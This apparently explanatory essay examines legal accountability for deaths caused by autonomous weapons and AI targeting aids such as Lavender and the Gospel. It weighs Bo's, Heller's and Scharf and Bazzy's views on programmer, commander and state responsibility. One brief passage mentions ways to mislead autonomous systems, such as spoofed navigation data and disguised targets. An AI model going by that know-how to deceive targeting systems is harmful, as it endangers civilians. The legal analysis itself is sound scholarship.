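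The criminal investigation of Uber ended in March 2019. Eight months later the US National Transportation Safety Board found failings by both the driver and the company. In 2020 prosecutors charged the driver, Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Bo considers the case typical of a tendency to blame the users of autonomous systems and overlook the people who build them.

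Bo compares cars with weapons because both depend on software that recognises objects. In 2016 a Tesla's sensors apparently failed to distinguish a white truck from the bright sky behind it, and the driver died. A weapon that misidentifies a bus as a tank makes a similar error. Bo uses "programmer" to mean a person who writes programs that give instructions to computers, and she admits that this simplifies a process that also involves data labellers, component makers and many others.

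### Which errors are the programmer's

Bo sorts the possible errors by whether the programmer had control over them. For weapons, the main categories are these:

| Cause of the error | Could the programmer be responsible? |
|---|---|
| Poor design of the algorithm that identifies objects or predicts behaviour | Yes, in principle |
| Wrong labels in the training data | Usually not, if the programmer could not foresee them |
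| Jamming or another communications failure | Usually not |
| Hacking, or an enemy who disguises a target | Only if the attack was foreseeable and the programmer could have protected the system against it |
| Changes in enemy tactics that were hard to foresee | No |

*Are programmers in or 'out of' control?* (Bo 2022), an earlier version of the chapter, gives the example of labelling mistakes made by an outside annotation company. Somebody may be responsible for those mistakes, but not the programmer.

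These categories depend on what programmers know, so they will probably change. Bo assumes programmers do not yet understand the reliability of their data well enough to have a legal duty to check it, but accepts that one day they may. She also cites a 2021 report by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research that lists several ways to mislead an autonomous system, including false navigation data and disguised targets. A programmer who has read such a list will find it harder to claim that these attacks were unforeseeable.

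A war crime under the Rome Statute must also be associated with an armed conflict, but a programmer may have finished work years before the war began. Bo replies that programmers sometimes update a weapon or adjust its target settings before or during an operation, when they may be able to foresee the risks of a particular attack. She also argues that a programmer's control can continue after the programming is done, because the effects of the programming appear when the weapon is used. Her argument is convincing for a programmer who changes a target profile during the war, but less so for one who left the company five years earlier.

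### Who caused the attack

To convict the programmer, a prosecutor must also connect the programming to the attack. The usual starting point is the "but for" test, under which conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works well when one person shoots another in the chest, but in the bus case it includes too many people. The weapon would not have hit the bus without the programmer's code, but the same may be true of the labeller's work, the camera maker's lens and the commander's order.

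National systems narrow the test in various ways. Under the Model Penal Code, a model statute for American states, the question in cases of recklessness and negligence is whether the harm was within the risk that the accused knew or should have known about. Under some German theories, the question is whether the accused created or increased a risk that the law was meant to prevent. International criminal law has a much less developed theory of causation. Bo draws on work by Marjolein Cupido, who suggests that international courts could borrow from these national theories.

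For Bo, a programmer can have caused an attack only if they were able to understand and foresee the risk, and preventing it was part of their own job, or "functional obligations". Suppose a programmer writes the software that distinguishes tanks from buses, and tests show that it often confuses them. A colleague who works on obstacle avoidance hears about the results. Both can foresee the danger, but only the first was supposed to prevent it, so only the first can have caused a resulting attack in Bo's sense.

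The second condition protects people in large teams from liability for everything their colleagues do, but it can also leave no one liable for an error. According to Bo, a car's controls and displays are arguably not the programmer's job, and a badly designed display may excuse a driver who failed to react. If the driver is excused and investigators cannot identify who was responsible for the display, no one will be held liable for the death.

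### Carelessness on the road and in war

Criminal liability for road deaths differs most from liability for war crimes in the state of mind required. Under the Model Penal Code, a reckless killing is manslaughter and a careless one can be negligent homicide. German law also punishes negligent killing. A programmer who should have noticed that a car's software failed to detect pedestrians might therefore be convicted after a fatal accident.

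Someone who makes the same careless mistake when programming a weapon commits no war crime, even if the weapon destroys a bus full of people. Bo warns that if courts also exclude recklessness and dolus eventualis, programmers will escape responsibility in most of the cases she expects.

The same problem arises if the programmer fails to warn users about a known type of error. Bo discusses missing warnings and instructions as a form of negligence that can contribute to a user's failure to intervene. If a careless programmer doesn't mention in the manual that the weapon can mistake buses for tanks, the supervisor may not recognise the danger when a bus appears on the screen. If the weapon then attacks the bus, both have contributed to the deaths without committing a war crime.

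Bo considers programmers only as direct perpetrators, alone or with others, and leaves aside aiding and assisting, which has its own requirements. This omission matters because a programmer who adjusts a weapon for a commander known to be planning an attack on civilians looks more like an accomplice than a perpetrator. A charge of aiding would be much less useful in the bus case, where the user may not have committed a crime that anyone could have aided.

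Bo does not think prosecutors should always look for a programmer to charge. She calls criminal responsibility "the last resort measure", for serious harm and a culpable state of mind (quoted in Asser Institute, 2022). She worries that too much emphasis on prosecution could hold back technology that might reduce road deaths and civilian casualties in war. Civil liability, product liability or state responsibility may often be more suitable, as may corporate criminal liability where national law allows it. The ICC cannot try a company, but in a case like Uber's, a national court that can would not need to single out one programmer from the team.

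## AI-assisted targeting and responsibility spread over many people

A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no court has identified a guilty individual. This is useful when an analyst, a commander, a software developer and whoever set the system's thresholds have all contributed to the same strike. The 2022 SIPRI report by Bo, Laura Bruun and Vincent Boulanin therefore treats state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility together.

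In a year-long project, Bo and colleagues combined desk research with an online workshop for legal experts and background interviews with state representatives and scholars. This method is good for finding where lawyers and officials disagree, but it cannot show whether investigators could apply the rules to a real strike.

### State responsibility and individual guilt

A state bears collective responsibility for any breach of IHL by people whose conduct the law attributes to it, including a soldier who skips a required precaution. Criminal responsibility is personal and covers only certain serious violations.

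Bo and colleagues found four obstacles to tracing a violation to the people responsible. States disagree about what international humanitarian law (IHL) requires of people who use an autonomous weapon system (AWS), so it may be unclear whether anyone broke a rule. The weapons' unpredictability revives old disputes about recklessness, and about whether an unintended incident breaches IHL at all. Many people help to develop and use an AWS, and it is unsettled what each of them must do. Opaque software can make an attack hard to reconstruct, although digital logs might sometimes make it easier.

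They recommend that states work out who must do what, when and where. They also recommend that states exchange information about their legal reviews, training and investigations, and set both limits on the technology and standards of knowledge and care for its users. These steps would help a prosecutor show that a particular officer had neglected a particular duty. But the steps would not change the definition of any war crime, so an officer who was merely careless would still usually be acquitted.

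The international lawyer Magdalena Pacholska focuses more on the state. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2023), she accepts that military AI may complicate individual responsibility but argues that it raises no unique problem for state responsibility. A commander, who acts for the state, must still authorise the weapon's use. If armies ever field weapons that can change their own rules of operation, she suggests treating those weapons much like state organs.

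Pacholska traces the remaining difficulties to IHL's long-standing uncertainty about mistakes. If Jain is right that an honest and reasonable mistake breaches no rule, the state is not responsible for it either. So although state responsibility does not require proving a guilty mind, it still depends on the disputed question of whether a mistaken attack is unlawful.

### How approval becomes a formality

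Bo has studied AI-DSS mainly with Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine where the software enters the process armed forces use to choose targets that serve a commander's aims, strike them and assess the results. They argue that it is increasingly used in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. By the time a target reaches the person who must approve it, the software may already have selected which people or buildings to flag and what information to display about them. The approver can reject the target but may have no practical way to repeat that work.

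Bo and Dorsey (2024) argue in *The ‘Need’ for Speed* that the speed and scale of these systems can leave too little time to meet the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. According to reporting they cite, Israeli forces used to generate about 50 targets in Gaza a year, whereas the Gospel could generate more than 100 a day. People under pressure are more likely to defer to a machine, and they tend to prefer action to inaction even when waiting would be better. One Israeli source described an incentive that added to this pressure: "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

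US forces have since reportedly used AI-assisted targeting at a greater scale. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) describes US operations in Iran in which AI-assisted systems reportedly helped to identify, locate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Many teams can work at once, so this average does not measure how long anyone spent on a particular target.

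### Lavender and the Gospel

Much of what the public knows about Israel's systems comes from *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner *Local Call*, whose reporting relied on unnamed intelligence officers. The Gospel mainly identifies buildings, while Lavender identifies people. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) write in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that Lavender reportedly scored Palestinians from 1 to 100 on their similarity to Hamas operatives, using data such as WhatsApp groups and frequent changes of phone or address. People who scored above a threshold became potential targets. Lavender reportedly flagged as many as 37,000 men at first.

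One source told *+972* that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and that he would spend about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male. Bo uses this account as evidence that staff relied on the software for most of the thinking. At that pace, one analyst could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check would catch a woman whom the system had flagged by mistake, but not a male civilian.

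The reports put Lavender's accuracy at about 90 per cent. If that figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the men on it were listed wrongly. But the figure depends on what counts as an error, and one source said that the numbers kept changing with "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". Whoever set that bar may have affected more lives than any analyst who approved a name.

Israel describes the process differently. According to an article in JUSTICE, a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, the Israeli military uses these systems only to gather intelligence at an early stage. People then corroborate the information, and legal advisers review the proposed attack. The military also maintains that its procedures ensure meaningful human involvement. Both accounts could be partly true, since officers can rush through a review that the written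 procedure requires. To find out, a prosecutor would need the orders, the system's logs and records of the time spent on each file, all of which the military holds.

The software may also hinder prosecution less than the debate suggests. Bo and Dorsey list other decisions that *+972* reported: attacking men in their family homes, using unguided bombs against junior targets, and accepting up to 20 civilian deaths for each low-level Hamas member. If the reports are right, people adopted those policies. A court could ask the officers who set the 20-death allowance what they knew and why they chose that number, without understanding how Lavender calculated a score.

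The same point applies to the strike on the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari in late 2023. According to reporting that Scharf and Bazzy cite, an experimental AI tool estimated his location from intercepted calls. The strike killed him and more than 125 civilians, and officers had approved it despite internal warnings that it would require destroying several apartment buildings. The tool had apparently found the right man, and the people who approved the strike had been warned about the buildings. A court would mainly have to decide whether the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive and whether those people knew it, just as if a human informant had found him. Scharf and Bazzy, however, present the strike as an example of AI complicating accountability.

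### Would more accurate machines narrow the gap?

Kevin Jon Heller's objection that honest mistakes and malfunctions already go unpunished is part of a wider argument about human soldiers. Heller (2023) argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and is never afraid, when real soldiers are biased, tired and frightened. He expects that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with IHL better than human soldiers do and misidentify fewer targets.

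If he is right, autonomous weapons could reduce the number of civilian deaths for which nobody is held responsible. Rejecting them because of the responsibility gap would then mean accepting more civilian deaths in order to have a person to blame. Even then, there would often be nobody to blame under present law, because a soldier who honestly mistook a van for a tank would be acquitted.

Whether the gap grows depends partly on whether one measures the number of unpunished attacks or their share of all wrongful attacks. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 40 civilian vehicles and prosecutors can convict someone in 4 of those cases. In the same battles, an AWS would have wrongly attacked 20, with nobody to convict. The number of unpunished attacks falls from 36 to 20, but the unpunished share rises from 90 to 100 per cent. Heller's argument is strong if the number matters most, as it surely does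 to the people in the vehicles. It is weaker if a legal system must also be able to condemn the attacks that do happen.

Bo replies that the comparison is too simple, because people and machines make errors together. People choose the training data and define the target profile, and the software then shapes what other people see and decide. She borrows from Jonathan Kwik the idea of a "forced error", a human mistake that earlier conditions in the system made inevitable. An analyst who has 20 seconds and a screen that shows little except a name and a score may make that kind of mistake. Counting it as simply human or simply mechanical would be misleading.

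This complicates Heller's comparison but does not rule it out, because one can still count all the wrongful attacks by an army that uses the software and by an army that does not. More seriously, Bo points out that nobody has good statistics on how often soldiers choose the wrong target. She also cites medical research in which people tolerated fewer errors from AI than from humans, so even good statistics might not settle what error rate is acceptable.

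Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that some evidence does exist, including psychological experiments, misidentification figures from Afghanistan and Iraq, and records of how accurately soldiers shoot. The shooting records are of limited help here because a soldier can shoot accurately at the wrong target. Heller also places the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. If Bo is right about the missing statistics, many states could not meet that burden, which by Heller's own test would count against using the weapon.

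Comparing error rates can also hide the effect of scale. An army that attacked 50 targets a year and was wrong half the time would make 25 errors a year. If it then attacked 100 targets a day and was wrong one time in ten, it would make 10 errors a day and pass the old annual total on the third day. Heller might reply that the extra attacks could shorten the war, which may be true but is a separate argument from the one about accuracy.

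Bo's other answer to Heller, who asks whether autonomous weapons would widen the existing gap, is to ask why anyone should accept that gap. She attributes the gap partly to laws that mainly punish intended harm and partly to a lack of political will. She also quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how responsibility disappears in conventional strikes. In their account, the person who estimates casualties feels pressure from the commander, the commander trusts the intelligence, and afterwards everyone can blame a flaw in somebody else's work.

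Both views can be right, since an autonomous weapon might be no worse than a platoon and the law might still be too lenient towards both. But Bo's answer then supports reforming the law on all careless attacks, with or without AI, and gives no special reason to avoid autonomous weapons. The argument against AI in particular has to rest on her claim that AI adds people, stages and opacity to a process in which responsibility was already hard to establish.

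Heller's rejoinder covers accuracy, the nature of IHL and human-machine teams, but does not return to the accountability gap. He concedes to Bo that these teams should be studied, but notes that some states, such as Ukraine, use autonomous weapons to replace soldiers directly. He accepts that automation bias is real and powerful, but argues that it causes harm only when the machine is wrong, and that when the machine is right, the danger comes from soldiers who distrust it. He concludes that people should be in the loop unless we can trust the weapon, in which case they should be left out.

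This would be good advice if systems were either reliable or unreliable, but reliability is a matter of degree. If a system is right nine times in ten, the person is there to catch the tenth case, which automation bias makes them likely to miss. Removing the person might still save lives if that person rejects more good recommendations than bad ones. But it would also remove the last human decision about a particular target, and with it the evidence a prosecutor would most want.

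### Whose attack was it?

Bo expects the law to adapt as the human role shrinks to supervision. More cases would concern a failure to oversee a system, and courts would rely less on direct intent and more on what a person knew or could foresee about the risk. Foreseeability would also become central to causation, although some software may be too opaque for a court to judge what was foreseeable. She warns that the wrong people could be held responsible, as in some aviation cases where pilots were still blamed after automated systems had taken over much of the flying.

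The expected shift towards criminal responsibility for omissions fits autonomous weapons better than AI decision-support systems, because a supervisor who lets a weapon continue has failed to act, while an analyst who approves a strike has acted, even if with little thought. With a decision-support system, the analyst's state of mind is harder for a prosecutor to prove than the act.

Gaeta questions whether an attack by an AWS is always its user's act. When an AWS destroys the kind of target its user sent it to destroy, it is natural to call the attack the user's act. If the system fails and attacks a bus instead, Gaeta thinks it is unclear whether the attack is still the act of the user or commander. If it is not, the prosecutor cannot establish the actus reus, and the question of recklessness does not arise. This doubt is weaker for an AI-DSS because a person orders each strike.

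Article 36 of AP I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Gaeta also suggests that if this duty binds individual reviewers as well, those who seriously neglect it might be criminally responsible. A reviewer with months to study the test results is in some ways easier to blame than an analyst with 20 seconds. But many states might never review an AI-DSS because, as Bo and Dorsey point out, such software does not fit squarely within the legal category of weapons, means and methods of warfare. Israel has not ratified AP I, so Article 36 does not bind it in any case.

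Bo and Dorsey want states to consider legal reviews of AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS) and to discuss regulating them in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. They advise against adding AI-DSS to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, because that could slow talks that have already made progress.

No trial has yet shown which of Bo's predictions is right. Bo wrote in 2025 that, as of that spring, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime involving an AWS or another AI targeting system. Scharf and Bazzy still argued by analogy with older cases in their 2026 article. Investigators may also struggle to learn what happened. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) begin *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* with the US bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed at least 157 people. Four and a half months later, the US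 Department of Defense had issued no official statement about it.

### Digital subordinates and digital co-perpetrators

Scharf and Bazzy think courts could close the gap without a new treaty. They reject strict liability because it would punish people without fault and require amending the Rome Statute. Instead, they would treat an AI-DSS as a "digital subordinate". The people with authority over it would have to train, monitor and correct it, and could be liable for violations they should have known about. These people would include developers and procurement officers as well as military commanders.

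That proposal faces the objection Spadaro made about autonomous weapons: a commander is liable for a subordinate's crime, and software cannot commit one. Scharf and Bazzy agree that AI has no intent and place the duty to discipline on the humans around it, but this still leaves no subordinate's crime for which a commander could be liable. They also acknowledge that command responsibility has traditionally required effective control over subordinates. A procurement officer who bought a system two years earlier has no such control during an attack.

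Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and convicting the people who knowingly contributed to what it did as accessories. They rely on the ICC's 2014 judgment against Germain Katanga, who supplied weapons and support for an attack on the Congolese village of Bogoro. The judges convicted him as an accessory although he had not carried out the crimes himself. Scharf and Bazzy argue that a programmer or commander who knows that a system carries a substantial risk of unlawful harm, and contributes anyway, is in a similar position.

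The analogy is limited because Katanga helped a group that intended to attack civilians. The provision used to convict him requires a group "acting with a common purpose", and an accessory must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that it intends to commit the crime. If an army is trying to hit Hamas fighters and its software picks out the wrong man, there may be no criminal intention for anyone to know about. Scharf and Bazzy would also include people who "should have known" about the danger, but this provision does not contain that negligence standard.

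Bo, Scharf and Bazzy would all hold some people responsible for knowingly taking risks with civilian lives, and none of them would limit responsibility to the analyst who pressed the button. Bo would have judges openly widen the crime of attacking civilians, whereas Scharf and Bazzy would keep its definition and widen the rules on who counts as taking part in it. Under Scharf and Bazzy's approach, a prosecutor would still have to find someone who had committed the crime.
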